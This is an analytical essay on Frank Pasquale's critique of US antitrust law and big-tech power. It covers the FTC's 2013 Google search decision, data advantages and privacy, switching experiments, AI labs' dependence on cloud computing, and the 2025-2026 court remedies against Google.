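# Frank Pasquale on antitrust and concentrated power in big tech and AI

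## The antitrust law Pasquale criticizes and the Google case that prompted him

Frank Pasquale is an American legal scholar who studies the power of large internet firms and how law might limit it. He argues that the firms with the most data about people gain power that customers cannot check by switching to a competitor. He thinks American antitrust law, which targets monopolization, cartels and mergers that harm competition, does little about that power. He made this argument in two 2013 essays responding to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. The FTC had just dropped the most publicized part of its case against Google. In the essays, Pasquale asked government to monitor dominant firms and doubted that policy could create rivals to them. By 2018 he also supported blocking mergers and breaking up some companies.

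### Pasquale's work

Pasquale joined Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School in 2023, after posts at Seton Hall, Maryland and Brooklyn. He studies the law of artificial intelligence and algorithms and, according to Singapore Management University's profile, *Frank Pasquale*, has published more than 80 articles and book chapters. Much of this work concerns platforms, firms that connect users with sellers, advertisers or content and rank what users see. He often raises the concern that outsiders cannot tell a fair ranking from a self-serving one because they cannot see how the ranking works.

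- **2008:** "Federal Search Commission?", with Oren Bracha, on fairness and accountability in search, and "Internet Nondiscrimination Principles", on rules for both network carriers and search engines. In the same year he testified to a congressional committee about Google's market power.
- **2010:** "Beyond Innovation and Competition", on the need for "qualified transparency" in internet intermediaries.
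- **2013:** *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*, on the Google decision, and *Privacy, Antitrust, and Power*, which joins the same complaint to a critique of privacy law.
- **2015:** *The Black Box Society*, his best-known book, on secret algorithms in reputation, search and finance.
- **2020:** *New Laws of Robotics*, on defending human expertise as AI spreads.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Frank Pasquale*, also lists "Licensure as Data Governance", an essay in which he turns to licensing.

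### Monopoly is lawful, monopolizing is not

An American company may hold a monopoly without breaking the law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolizing, which roughly means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out instead of by serving customers better. The FTC works mainly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition," including monopolization. Under either law, a complainant who proves that a search engine handles nearly all searches must still identify a practice and show that it harmed competition.

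Pasquale traces the difficulty of doing so to Robert Bork, a law professor and later a federal judge, whose book *The Antitrust Paradox* appeared in 1978. Antitrust lawyers had usually defended their interventions by arguing that only competition would make firms innovate, cut prices and improve quality. Bork asked instead how the dominant firm had become dominant. He argued that customers had often chosen it because it was better, so a large market share could be evidence of merit as easily as of power. The paradox in his title is that a law punishing dominance would then take away the greatest reward for competing well.

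If courts cannot use market share to distinguish merit from abuse, they need another test. Bork proposed harm to consumers, which he said was all Congress meant to prevent when it passed the Sherman Act in 1890. He would still have banned price-fixing cartels and mergers that create monopolies, but he thought most agreements between a firm and its suppliers or distributors did consumers no harm. The Supreme Court adopted his reading of the Act in 1979. It became the consumer welfare standard, under which conduct is unlawful only if it harms consumers, mostly through price, output or quality. Many scholars, including Pasquale, think Bork got the history wrong. Pasquale describes the early antitrust laws as an attempt to break up business power before it could capture the legislature.

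Pasquale objects to the standard itself because it favors effects that are quick and easy to see. A practice that helps consumers slightly today tends to pass, even if the firm is using profits from one monopoly to undercut competitors in a neighboring market. Search makes the problem worse because users pay no money, so a court has no price to examine and is left to judge quality. Antitrust law, he writes, has been "slow to recognize privacy as a dimension of product quality".

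Bork's argument still has force in Google's case, and Pasquale partly accepts it, writing in the same essay that the dominant services are far superior to the also-rans. Bork would credit the firm for that superiority, but Pasquale attributes much of it to the data advantage, the lead a firm gains when more users give it more data. He does not think that kind of lead should earn a firm the same deference.

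Once conduct is found unlawful, courts or regulators must choose a remedy. Structural remedies change who owns what, for instance by splitting a company or undoing a merger, while behavioral remedies leave the company whole and require or forbid certain conduct. European regulators imposed a behavioral remedy on Microsoft when they made it offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, and they fined it €561 million after it left the choice screen off some versions. US officials also used one when they let Google buy ITA, whose software supplies flight prices to travel sites, on the condition that Google keep licensing the software to others for five years. As the Microsoft fine suggests, behavioral remedies depend on someone checking that the firm complies.

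### The FTC closes the search case

Google is a general search engine. Yelp (local businesses) and Nextag and Foundem (price comparison) each search a single category, and the trade calls them vertical search engines. Google had built its own vertical services, and these rivals accused it of placing its own shopping and local results in a prominent box, which pushed the ordinary links down the page, and of altering its ranking algorithms to demote competing sites. Together, these alleged practices became known as "search bias". Pasquale explains the worry with an imaginary company that always ranks in the top five results, while a worse competitor appears on page five or six. Google buys the competitor, which then dominates the first page while the better company drops out of sight. The example raises the question of whether the law should offer the better company anything.

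On January 3, 2013, after an inquiry of about 20 months, the FTC decided not to act on search bias. It explained why in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013). The commissioners had asked whether Google changed its results primarily to exclude competitors or to improve its product. They concluded that "in the main" Google had wanted to improve its results, and that any harm to rivals was incidental.

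Before the commissioners reached this view, FTC staff had reviewed more than nine million pages of documents and questioned Google executives under oath, and FTC economists had studied how users' clicks changed after the redesigns. The commissioners reported that Google typically tested its vertical content and moved it lower when it made results worse for users. They also noted that other general search engines had adopted many similar designs, which is hard to explain if the designs' only purpose was to hurt Google's rivals. They acknowledged that, for shopping queries, Google had removed all but one or two comparison sites from the first page, and that those sites lost significant traffic. But the change also gave users a greater variety of websites, and the commissioners did not want to second-guess a product design with a plausible benefit.

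On other matters, Google promised to stop "scraping", or copying rivals' content such as reviews into its own services, and to drop contract terms that made it hard for advertisers to run the same campaign on other search engines. Commissioner Rosch (2013), in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, complained that this pledge was not binding. In its closing letter to Google's lawyer, the FTC (2013) warned against reading the closure of the investigation as a determination that no violation had occurred.

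### Pasquale's objection

The FTC's public explanation is four pages long, with only a few lines on the last page. (Pasquale gives the length as one, two or four pages in different places; the smaller numbers seem to count only the reasoning.) His main objection in *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* is that nobody outside the agency could tell whether the FTC got the answer right. The FTC had not said how it defined harm, what hypotheses it had tested or what measurements had persuaded it that users were better off. He writes that a student who handed in four pages saying there was no real problem would fail the course.

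Pasquale seized on a remark by the director of the FTC's Bureau of Economics, who had assured the *New York Times* that "we kick the tires hard" on data. He wanted the agency to go deeper by hiring computer scientists who could trace how the ranking algorithms had changed over time and find out whether managers had steered those changes. Without that, he concluded, "a black box investigation exonerated a black box search engine".

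Part of this criticism is overstated, because the commissioners did give a legal test, the primary purpose of the change, and did name the kinds of evidence they relied on. But Pasquale is right that they published no figures and did not explain how large a loss to rivals would have outweighed a given gain to users. This matters more in search than in most markets because people use search engines to find what they do not already know about, so they will rarely notice what is missing.

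The same difficulty lies behind his answer to the FTC's point about rival engines. In a footnote to *Privacy, Antitrust, and Power*, Pasquale objects that the FTC chairman never considered a "lemons equilibrium", a market in which buyers cannot judge quality, so sellers gain nothing by offering it and all offer something worse. If search is such a market, similar designs at Google and Bing prove little about what is good for users. The logic is fair, but he offers no evidence that search results had deteriorated in this way, and the FTC at least had click data suggesting otherwise.

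### What the staff had advised

Pasquale knew from press reports that FTC staff had written a memo of more than 100 pages in favor of suing. He wondered in print whether they had changed their minds within 90 days or whether political appointees had overruled them. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* requested FTC records, and the agency mistakenly sent it the even-numbered pages of the 169-page memo, as Edelman explains in *Beyond the FTC Memorandum*. Those pages partly answered Pasquale's question. Politico published a fuller set of 312 pages in 2021.

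The FTC's staff lawyers did not recommend suing Google over search bias. They called it "a close call" in their memo of August 8, 2012, which the agency released in part (FTC, 2012). They thought that the precedents were unfavorable and that Google could legitimately say some of its changes helped users. *The FTC Did Not 'Fumble the Future' in Its Google Search Investigation* (Manne and Auer, 2021) quotes the passage at length to defend the agency. The FTC therefore did not overrule its staff on search bias, the issue Pasquale wrote about. The same lawyers did recommend a complaint over three other practices: scraping, restrictions on advertisers, and exclusive agreements to supply search to other websites. When the memo leaked, the FTC (2015) correctly replied that its search decision matched the advice of its bureaus and general counsel, but it described the recommendation to sue over the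 other practices only as "concerns" that some staff attorneys had raised.

The memo also contained evidence that the public statement had left out. Google used human raters to judge its results, and in experiments in 2006 the raters preferred pages from competing comparison-shopping sites. According to Edelman, Google then changed the rating criteria twice, until those sites no longer rated well. Edelman consults for Google's competitors, but he is quoting Google documents that the staff had cited. There may be an innocent explanation. Still, the four-page statement told readers that Google tested its changes on users without mentioning this episode, which is close to what Pasquale had complained of.

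FTC staff disagreed about how much the vertical sites depended on Google. The economists used data from the analytics firm Comscore and estimated that Google supplied 10 to 20 percent of traffic to such sites. The lawyers used figures from Yelp and arrived at 92 percent for local review sites. Manne and Auer point out that the higher figure covered only visits through a web browser, when 40 percent of Yelp's searches already came from its mobile apps. Dan Luu, a software engineer who worked at Google soon afterwards and has read the memos, finds the economists' reasoning worse than the lawyers'. He argues that they treated the market as static, when a site that steadily loses its supply of new users will shrink over time. Depending on the measure, Google's power to harm these companies ranged from slight to ruinous, and the commissioners did not publish which measure they had used.

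The lawyers had also advised suing over deals that made Google the default search engine on phones. The commissioners declined because mobile search was a small part of the market, a view that soon proved outdated, as EPIC notes in *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021). The lawyers had expected mobile search to grow. By Luu's account, they cited Google documents showing that mobile rose from 9.5 to 17.3 percent of searches during 2011. The economists replied that users could switch search engines with a few taps. Google nonetheless paid Apple and other companies a total of $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on their phones and browsers. Manne and Auer regard such payments as ordinary competition for a valuable spot, with some of the money reaching consumers through cheaper phones. The size of the payments is hard to reconcile with the economists' belief that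 defaults hardly matter, though it does not refute Manne and Auer. The Justice Department sued Google over such agreements in 2020, and court-ordered remedies followed in 2025 and 2026.

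## How data concentration entrenches dominant firms

In *Privacy, Antitrust, and Power*, Pasquale argues that a firm with enough data about its users becomes very hard to displace, even if it never breaks antitrust law. His case against Google therefore does not depend on the FTC's 2013 decision being wrong. People do not choose services for their privacy, so firms gain little by offering it. The largest service's data advantage keeps attracting users, and the longer they stay, the more they lose by leaving. He concludes that a dominant firm has little reason to treat its users' data well. In his view, privacy and antitrust law should focus on the firm's power over its users, and much less on user consent or market efficiency.

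### Do people shop for privacy?

Pasquale attacks the view that privacy is just a product feature. On this view, someone who cares about crash protection buys a Volvo instead of a Ford, and someone who cares about privacy uses DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not collect personal data, instead of Google. It follows, on the same view, that if few people pick DuckDuckGo, few people care much about privacy, and government has little reason to step in.

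Consumer choice only works if people know what they are choosing between. Pasquale cites a study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues that followed 45,091 households as they browsed the sites of 66 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and those few left too quickly to have read much of it. He also cites an estimate that reading a year's worth of privacy policies would take 76 working days. He doubts that reading them would help much. Even if a person avoided mentioning an illness on Gmail or Facebook, a data broker might infer it from credit records or the websites they visit.

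This is good evidence that people do not choose services by their privacy terms, but it does not show that they would choose differently if they understood those terms. Manne and Sperry (2015), in *The Problems and Perils of Bootstrapping Privacy and Data into an Antitrust Framework*, think most would not. They point out that consumers almost always take a free app with ads over a 99-cent version without them. (Their institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, has received support from Google, Amazon and Facebook.) But that choice mostly reflects how people feel about visible ads, and is much weaker evidence of how they feel about profiling they cannot see.

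Cooper (2013), in *Privacy and Antitrust*, objects to treating privacy as a form of quality. A cookie maker with market power can use less sugar and keep the savings, but a website that collects more data has to pay to store and analyze it, which it does in the hope of improving its content and selling better-targeted ads. Some users will like the result and others will find it creepy, so Cooper compares the change to a restaurant replacing corn with green beans. The cost argument is weak, because a firm can exploit its customers by raising revenue as well as by cutting costs. But differing tastes are a real problem for any regulator who wants to declare one level of privacy correct.

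Pasquale partly avoids that problem by favoring limits on how firms use data over limits on what they collect. In a footnote, he imagines one prosperous group with the time and money to manage what it discloses, and another too busy working several jobs to do so. If the law only lets individuals restrict collection, the first group will use that right to get further ahead. For example, a rule that stopped employers from using inferences about illness would protect both groups, whether or not they read privacy policies.

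Limiting how companies use data also helps answer an objection from law professor Randal Picker, who argued in 2008 that privacy rules can increase concentration. If the law stops two companies from sharing customer data but lets a single company use such data freely in-house, the two have a reason to merge. Pasquale cites this argument without directly rebutting it. A limit on use would remove much of that incentive if it applied to the merged company as strictly as it had to the two separate ones.

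Pasquale does not expect more competition to protect privacy. He gives the example of broadband providers, which responded to competitive pressure by looking for ways to sell information about their customers. In *Untangling Privacy and Competition*, Bamberger and Corren (2026) go further and argue that competition law works against privacy, because its analysis systematically favors corporate interests over consumer protection. Cooper agrees that the law can do little here, but he does not regard this as a defect. He notes that a lawful monopolist may charge whatever price it likes, and reasons that it may therefore collect as much data as it likes.

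### Learning from users

Pasquale explains the data advantage with an example in *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*. Suppose 100 people search for "alternatives to Microsoft Word software" on the same day and all of them pick the third result. The search engine can take this as a sign that the third result is the best and put it first the next day. Later users find what they want sooner, which gives them a reason to come back and supply more clicks. Pasquale calls this a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of those who already have much to receive more.

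A rival with a tenth of the traffic would see ten of these searches a day and need ten days to gather the same evidence. This delay hardly matters for a common search, since the rival will soon have seen plenty, but the rival may never learn which result is best for a phrase that people type a few times a year. Rare phrases can still make up a large share of searches. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that more than 38 percent of searches on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, were for phrases that users had entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

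People at Google have disagreed about how much having more data matters. Pasquale quotes the company's chief scientist, Peter Norvig, as saying that Google did not have better algorithms than everyone else, just "more data". Hal Varian, its chief economist, argued in 2015 that the benefits of additional data shrink quickly.

Critics doubt that data keeps competitors out. Manne and Sperry note that if Google knows someone's birthday, Facebook can know it too. Sokol and Comerford (2016), in *Antitrust and Regulating Big Data*, add that people share their data with several services, that data loses value as it ages, and that new firms need little of it to start. The dating app Tinder had no user data when it launched in 2012, but it led its market within a couple of years. WhatsApp competed with established networks by offering a cheap, simple messaging app.

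Birthdays are a poor comparison for clicks because anyone can ask for a birthday, but only Google observes which results people pick on Google. Its terms of service also forbade rivals to harvest that data. Data goes stale, which favors the incumbent because the firm with the most users collects the most fresh data. The examples show that a newcomer can enter some online markets without data, but Pasquale's claim is about general search and social networking. Entering search is also expensive for other reasons. By 2013 Microsoft had lost billions of dollars on Bing, and Quaero, a European project with about $450 million in public funding, had failed. Even Sokol and Comerford accept that scale in data is "indisputably, important" for quality.

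A federal court largely agreed with Pasquale about scale in August 2024, when it ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolized search. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that 13 months of its user data equaled more than 17 years of Bing's. The Congressional Research Service explained in *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) that Google broke the law through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, not by having all this data. Those contracts steered queries, and the data they generated, to Google.

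To measure what the data is worth, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search phrases that were new to Bing and tracked for a year how often users clicked the top result as Bing gathered more searches. People who search for a news event on its first day may click more than people who look it up later, so the researchers counted only changes in clicks that came from changes in the top result. Each doubling of the data brought roughly the same small gain. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In their model, forcing Google to share the data does not change its 88.9 percent share of US desktop search.

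That is a serious problem for the idea that data alone keeps Google dominant, although the researchers call this part of their work speculative. It covers only searches and clicks, not the cost of indexing the web. A new search engine would also be at a much bigger disadvantage than Bing, which is already large. By the same estimates, going from one search to 5,000 for a given phrase raises the click-through rate by about 6 percentage points.

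### Why users stay

Pasquale thinks "worse alternatives are one click away" would be more honest than the line Google's spokespeople liked to use, that competition is one click away. *When Antitrust Becomes Pro-Trust* (2017) lists what people lose by leaving Google or Facebook. A signed-in Google user may have a history of thousands of searches, which ordinary users have no practical way to transfer to another search engine. Someone who quits Facebook may lose old comments, and has to upload their photos elsewhere, set up new logins on sites where they signed in through Facebook, and persuade their friends to move.

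Pasquale accuses US antitrust officials of using three "myths" to excuse market power, including the belief that switching is easy. Another is the "heroic consumer", who constantly compares prices and quality. Someone who is late for a train will not try a second ride-hailing app to save three dollars, even if such savings would add up to millions across all riders. He also rejects the belief that platforms perfect markets by making sellers and workers compete as hard as possible. He thinks this belief led the FTC to warn cities against regulating Uber while doing little about Uber's conduct. He jokingly suggested that the agency auction its staff's jobs every year to the lowest bidders.

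Manne and Sperry answer that people do switch, as they did from MySpace to Facebook and from Yahoo and AltaVista to Google. Pasquale replies that far more people use these services now than when Google overtook its rivals, so the leader's advantage is larger. He has been right about search so far, since Google still had about 90 percent of the world market in 2024. But a firm can keep its share for many reasons, and Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate these reasons.

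Researchers recruited 2,354 American desktop users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. They then randomly assigned them to groups, including a control group in which market shares did not change.

| Task for Google users | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose a search engine, with help setting it up | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Use Bing for two weeks for $10, then choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
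| Make Bing the default for two days for $10, with no later instructions | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

Most people stayed with Google because they thought it was better, not because switching was difficult. Not many more left when the researchers made switching easy. Yet a third of those who accepted payment to try Bing kept it, and two thirds of these said it was better than they had expected. Among people who were still using Bing after the two-day change, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

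These results weaken Pasquale's claim that leaving is hard, at least for search, and support his claim that consumers do not compare alternatives. The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some users. Those users rated Bing lower, but the experiment could not detect any of them leaving. The best estimate was a fall of 3.4 percentage points in Bing's share, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about nine. Mehta's judgment cites internal Google experiments that similarly suggest Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

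Part of Google's lead also comes from user preference. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if everyone paid attention, knew how good Google and Bing were, and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent and Google would keep about three quarters of the market. So Google's lead seems to owe more to habit, and to people never having tried Bing, than to the data advantage that Pasquale emphasizes.

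The experiment covered only desktop search, and its participants were richer and better educated than average. It did not test social networks, where a user's friends are a much stronger reason to stay than a search history is. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Paying to keep data private

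If users will not leave, a dominant firm has little reason to offer them better privacy. Manne and Sperry reply that it also has little reason to offer worse privacy, because storing personal data for longer costs more than deleting it. But in Cooper's account of advertising, firms with more data can sell better-targeted ads, which gives them a reason to offer worse privacy.

Pasquale supports his conclusion with a thought experiment in which a user could pay a platform twice the discounted value of the data it expected to get from them, and the platform could not then use that data. If the data were worth $50 a year for ten years, then at a discount rate of 5 percent it would be worth about $386 today, and the user would pay about $772. The platform would receive twice what the data was worth to it, and anyone who valued their privacy at more than $772 would also benefit. Yet platforms did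 not offer such a deal, and Pasquale infers that power explains this better than efficiency does. The leaders of these firms, he writes, "are not simply in it for the money" and want to build platforms that nearly everyone must use.

This inference is weak because a platform has ordinary commercial reasons not to make the offer. Few people may be willing to pay $772. Those who are may be the people advertisers most want to reach, so a price based on the average user could lose money. And if Pasquale is right that each user's clicks improve the service for everyone else, a platform that gives up someone's data loses those improvements as well as advertising revenue.

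Ten years later, Meta offered something similar. From November 2023, Europeans could accept personalized ads on Facebook and Instagram or pay for a version without ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms. It found that Meta had not let users freely consent to having their personal data combined, or offered them a service that used less of it. The fine covered March to November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). After that period, Meta added a free version with less personalized ads, which the decision did not cover, as the International Center for Law & Economics noted in *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*.

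The European consumer group BEUC (2026) complained that Meta showed this free option late in the sequence of screens and described it in unclear, non-neutral language. In December the European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would give users a new choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data to see fully personalized ads and sharing less to see less personalized ads.

Meta's subscription shows that a dominant platform will sell users an exemption from personalized ads, at least under regulatory scrutiny. The exemption is narrower than what Pasquale imagined, since he wanted the data to be off limits for every purpose. The Commission's response fits his broader view quite well, because it did not accept that the option to pay made users' consent voluntary. But its solution still relies on individuals making a good choice on a screen, the kind of privacy protection Pasquale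 trusts least.

### Data and market power in AI

Pasquale's account of how firms become dominant does not fit AI developers very well. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field, though neither began with a search engine or social network full of personal data. If such data were decisive, Google and Meta should be well ahead of both. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in 2026 that AI labs now compete more on training environments than on data. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practices and is scored, and a lab can build or buy them without a billion users.

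The labs do depend on large technology companies for computing power. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars and received rights to a share of revenue, while the labs had committed to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The staff warned that these deals could make it costly for labs to change cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Pasquale's worry about firms that others cannot avoid applies here, but the scarce resource is computing power rather than personal data.

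User data could still become more important. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations is harder to leave than one that remembers nothing, for the reason Pasquale gave about search histories. It is unclear whether this will keep many people from switching, and the search experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

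## Breaking up, regulating or supervising dominant firms

In 2013 Pasquale wanted government to watch dominant firms and had little interest in replacing them. *Privacy, Antitrust, and Power* argued that policymakers should stop Google, Facebook and Apple from shutting out companies in neighboring fields, such as specialized search engines for Google or app developers for Apple, rather than try to produce another firm like them. Five years later he thought a hundred social networks might emerge if antitrust agencies did their job. US courts have since had to choose between breaking up Google and supervising it, and so far they have chosen supervision.

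### The technical committee

Pasquale took his model for monitoring from health privacy law. American patients can ask a hospital or insurer for a list of the people and companies that received their records. He wanted large internet firms to keep similar records and to report to a third party on how they use personal data, who buys it and how they secure it. Antitrust officials could use these records when a company like Yelp complained about its ranking.

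Pasquale proposed a technical committee for the rankings themselves, made up of outside experts with access to a company's systems. The precedent was the Microsoft case, in which a trial judge ordered the company split in two in 2000. An appeals court threw out the order a year later, and the Justice Department settled for rules of conduct, with a committee of experts to check that Microsoft followed them. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*, Pasquale asks for a similar body for Google and "quite possibly" for Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Twitter.

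When the FTC closed its case against Google, the company promised that for five years websites could keep their content out of its shopping, travel and local services without being ranked lower in its general search results. Pasquale asked what a site should do if it opted out and its ranking fell anyway. The FTC had not offered sites any procedure faster than a lawsuit.

When Senator Al Franken suggested a committee in 2011, Google's outside lawyer Susan Creighton replied that it could not keep up with the 500 changes the company made to its algorithm each year. Marvin Ammori and Luke Pelican, whose law firm had Google as a client, also thought a committee would be unworkable, citing Microsoft's experience. Microsoft's top antitrust lawyer said that the staff of Microsoft's committee had grown from 3 people to 40, and that most of the company's compliance work consisted of slow exchanges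 with them.

Pasquale replies that nobody needs to review all 500 changes. If a website suddenly falls dozens of places and can plausibly explain why Google would see it as a rival, a reviewer could examine the factors behind that fall, using the records Google already keeps when it tests changes. The reviewer would not have to publish the algorithm or show it to the website. In earlier work, Pasquale and Oren Bracha pointed to the secret court that oversees US foreign intelligence surveillance as a model. He also cites the rules Congress required after the 2008 financial crisis, under which a credit-rating agency that changes its methods must apply the change consistently and publish its reasons.

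This answers the complaint about speed, because reviewing a past demotion does not delay the next change. It is less convincing on cost. Many sites lose rank every year, and plenty could claim to be potential rivals, so the committee would need a cheap way to reject weak complaints. Pasquale notes that industry bodies quickly resolve 95 percent of the problems in false advertising investigations. But the evidence about a ranking is inside the company, whereas anyone can read an advertisement.

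A committee might also find that a change helped users and hurt a rival, which is roughly what the FTC thought it had found. Pasquale writes that what the reviewers do about their findings is "not my central concern at this time", and that simply telling consumers about possible bias would be useful. So in 2013 he had a way of getting better evidence, but no rule for deciding the hard cases.

### Jeffersonians and Hamiltonians

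Pasquale's 2018 essay in *American Affairs*, *Tech Platforms and the Knowledge Problem*, considers what government should do about a firm that is too powerful. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because no planner can gather all the scattered knowledge about prices and preferences. Pasquale thinks firms like Amazon now know enough about their customers and suppliers to attempt something like central planning. He divides the people who worry about this into two camps.

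The people Pasquale calls Jeffersonians want to break up giant firms. They include Barry Lynn and Matt Stoller of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and their colleague Lina Khan, who wrote a long critique of Amazon in the Yale Law Journal and later chaired the FTC. Their best argument, as he presents it, is about absentee ownership. A chain that buys a distant store judges it by crude figures and cares little about the town. Similarly, YouTube's profits depend on Google neglecting much of what is on the site, including disturbing videos that reach children. Several smaller video services might each look after their own material better.

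Hamiltonians accept the size of these firms and want the state to regulate them. Robert Atkinson and Michael Lind defend large companies in *Big Is Beautiful*, and Evgeny Morozov, on the left, argues that Google and Facebook are natural monopolies and improve as they pool more data. The precedent is utility regulation in the early twentieth century, when officials saw no sense in having ten phone companies dig up the same street. A Hamiltonian might set up a "Federal Search Commission" that could force Google to show alternatives to its own services.

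Pasquale combines the Jeffersonian and Hamiltonian approaches, using the Jeffersonian one mostly to stop large firms from growing larger. He writes that agencies should have blocked Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and should block other mergers that mainly add bargaining power. He is less hopeful about undoing old mergers, which he compares to unscrambling an omelet, and expects that Hamiltonians will have to monitor the firms that already dominate. He also thinks Jeffersonians romanticize small business, because most people will always work for someone else and a small company with few assets has little to lose by breaking labor law.

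Pasquale would add interoperability, meaning that users of one social network could reach people on another, as AT&T customers can call Verizon customers. This largely explains why he had become more optimistic about new competitors. In 2013 he stressed how hard it is for users to move all their friends to a new network, which interoperability would make unnecessary. It would help much less in search, where newcomers lack users' clicks.

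Where break-up is impractical, Pasquale wants rules like those for utilities. The state could require YouTube to carry certain content, as it has required cable networks to include local news. It could also cap the share of each transaction that Google, Amazon or Uber keeps. He borrows this idea from health insurance, where regulators often let insurers keep only 15 to 20 percent of premiums and make them spend the rest on care.

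The cap is the least developed of these proposals. Google's advertising exchange has long charged about 20 percent, and a federal court treated its ability to keep charging that much as evidence of monopoly power. A cap at the top of the insurers' range would not have lowered that fee. A platform could also get around a cap on commissions by charging sellers more for advertising or delivery. A firm that may keep only a fixed share of sales still earns more when prices rise, which is an old complaint about the insurance rule.

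### A test for acceptable size

Pasquale thinks a firm should be allowed to grow if it needs the scale to solve a real problem, but not if it only gains leverage over other people. A company that needs data to route a fleet of self-driving cars passes this test. Amazon passes if it buys equipment manufacturers to make a better Kindle, but not if it buys them mainly to gain power over suppliers or consumers. He does not accept "better service" or "cheaper inferences" about users as sufficient reasons for a merger that would give a platform overwhelming power over its advertisers.

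Google's purchase of the traffic app Waze in 2013 gave it both kinds of benefit. Pasquale imagines that even a progressive regulator might approve the deal, hoping the driving data would bring self-driving cars sooner, although the deal also strengthened Google's hold on maps. Jeffersonians answer that this kind of concentration discourages small companies from trying to develop such technology. Pasquale does not say who is right, and the test does not settle the question. I would want to know whether Google had to own Waze to get this benefit, or could have licensed the data. A regulator would also have had to guess at the benefit years in advance. Google's sister company Waymo now runs robotaxis, but they rely mainly on their own sensors and maps.

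Amazon is an easier case for him. Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for small business, describes how Amazon tracks the products that outside sellers list and then starts selling many of the popular ones itself. Pasquale accepts that this may raise productivity but still calls it unacceptable, because it concentrates power in Amazon and discourages other entrepreneurs. But supermarkets have copied popular brands for decades, and shoppers often like the cheaper version. So he must be weighing productivity gains against lost independence, and the test doesn't specify how much weight each should get. There was also a narrower remedy, which Amazon accepted in December 2022 when it promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' non-public data to compete with them.

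The test hardly helps with Facebook, which cut back outside developers' access to its data partly because it feared they could build their own versions of its map of who knows whom. Jeffersonians see a monopolist hoarding what future start-ups would need, while Hamiltonians see a sensible precaution, given that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data on tens of millions of people harvested through an outside app. Locking data in Facebook's servers keeps it from competitors, but also from blackmailers and data brokers. Pasquale calls this arrangement "security feudalism" and says that it "seems necessary".

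That is in tension with his call for interoperability in the same essay. A phone call between two networks carries little besides the call, but a post that travels between social networks may carry photos, comments and the names of people who never agreed to the transfer. The two positions are compatible if the interoperability standard lets messages through and forbids bulk copying, but someone would have to write and enforce that standard.

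A more general difficulty is that almost any firm can describe a real problem that its size helps to solve. Google told the FTC that its changes improved search, and the FTC believed it. The test shifts attention from prices to power, as Pasquale intends, but officials applying it face Hayek's knowledge problem too, because they need to know a lot about what the firm will do with its data.

### Two courts leave Google whole

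After Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had monopolized search, the Justice Department asked him to make it sell its Chrome browser. He refused on September 2, 2025. NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* quotes him as writing that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome or its Android operating system to impose any illegal restraint. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He let Google keep paying Apple and others to make it the default, because he feared that ending the payments would hurt those companies and their customers. He settled the details that December in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which limits default deals to one year.

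The second case concerned advertising technology. Many websites manage their ad space with a Google program called DFP and auction it on a Google exchange called AdX. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had broken the law, partly by tying the two together. The government wanted Google to sell both. On September 2, 2026, she refused to order the sales or to make Google publish DFP's auction logic as open-source code, as Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

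Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains why Brinkema rejected a break-up. The judge thought that it would be too complex, that sharing data and connecting to rivals' products would do the same job, and that courts do not use forced sales to remedy unlawful tying. She also faulted the government for not having a committed buyer. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* adds that appeals could delay a sale for years, while rules of conduct could start within a year, and that a sale might disrupt the small publishers who use DFP for free.

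The remedies she did order are substantial. AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Google's tool for advertisers may not discriminate in its bidding, and Google agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. The rules last six years, though the government had asked for fifteen.

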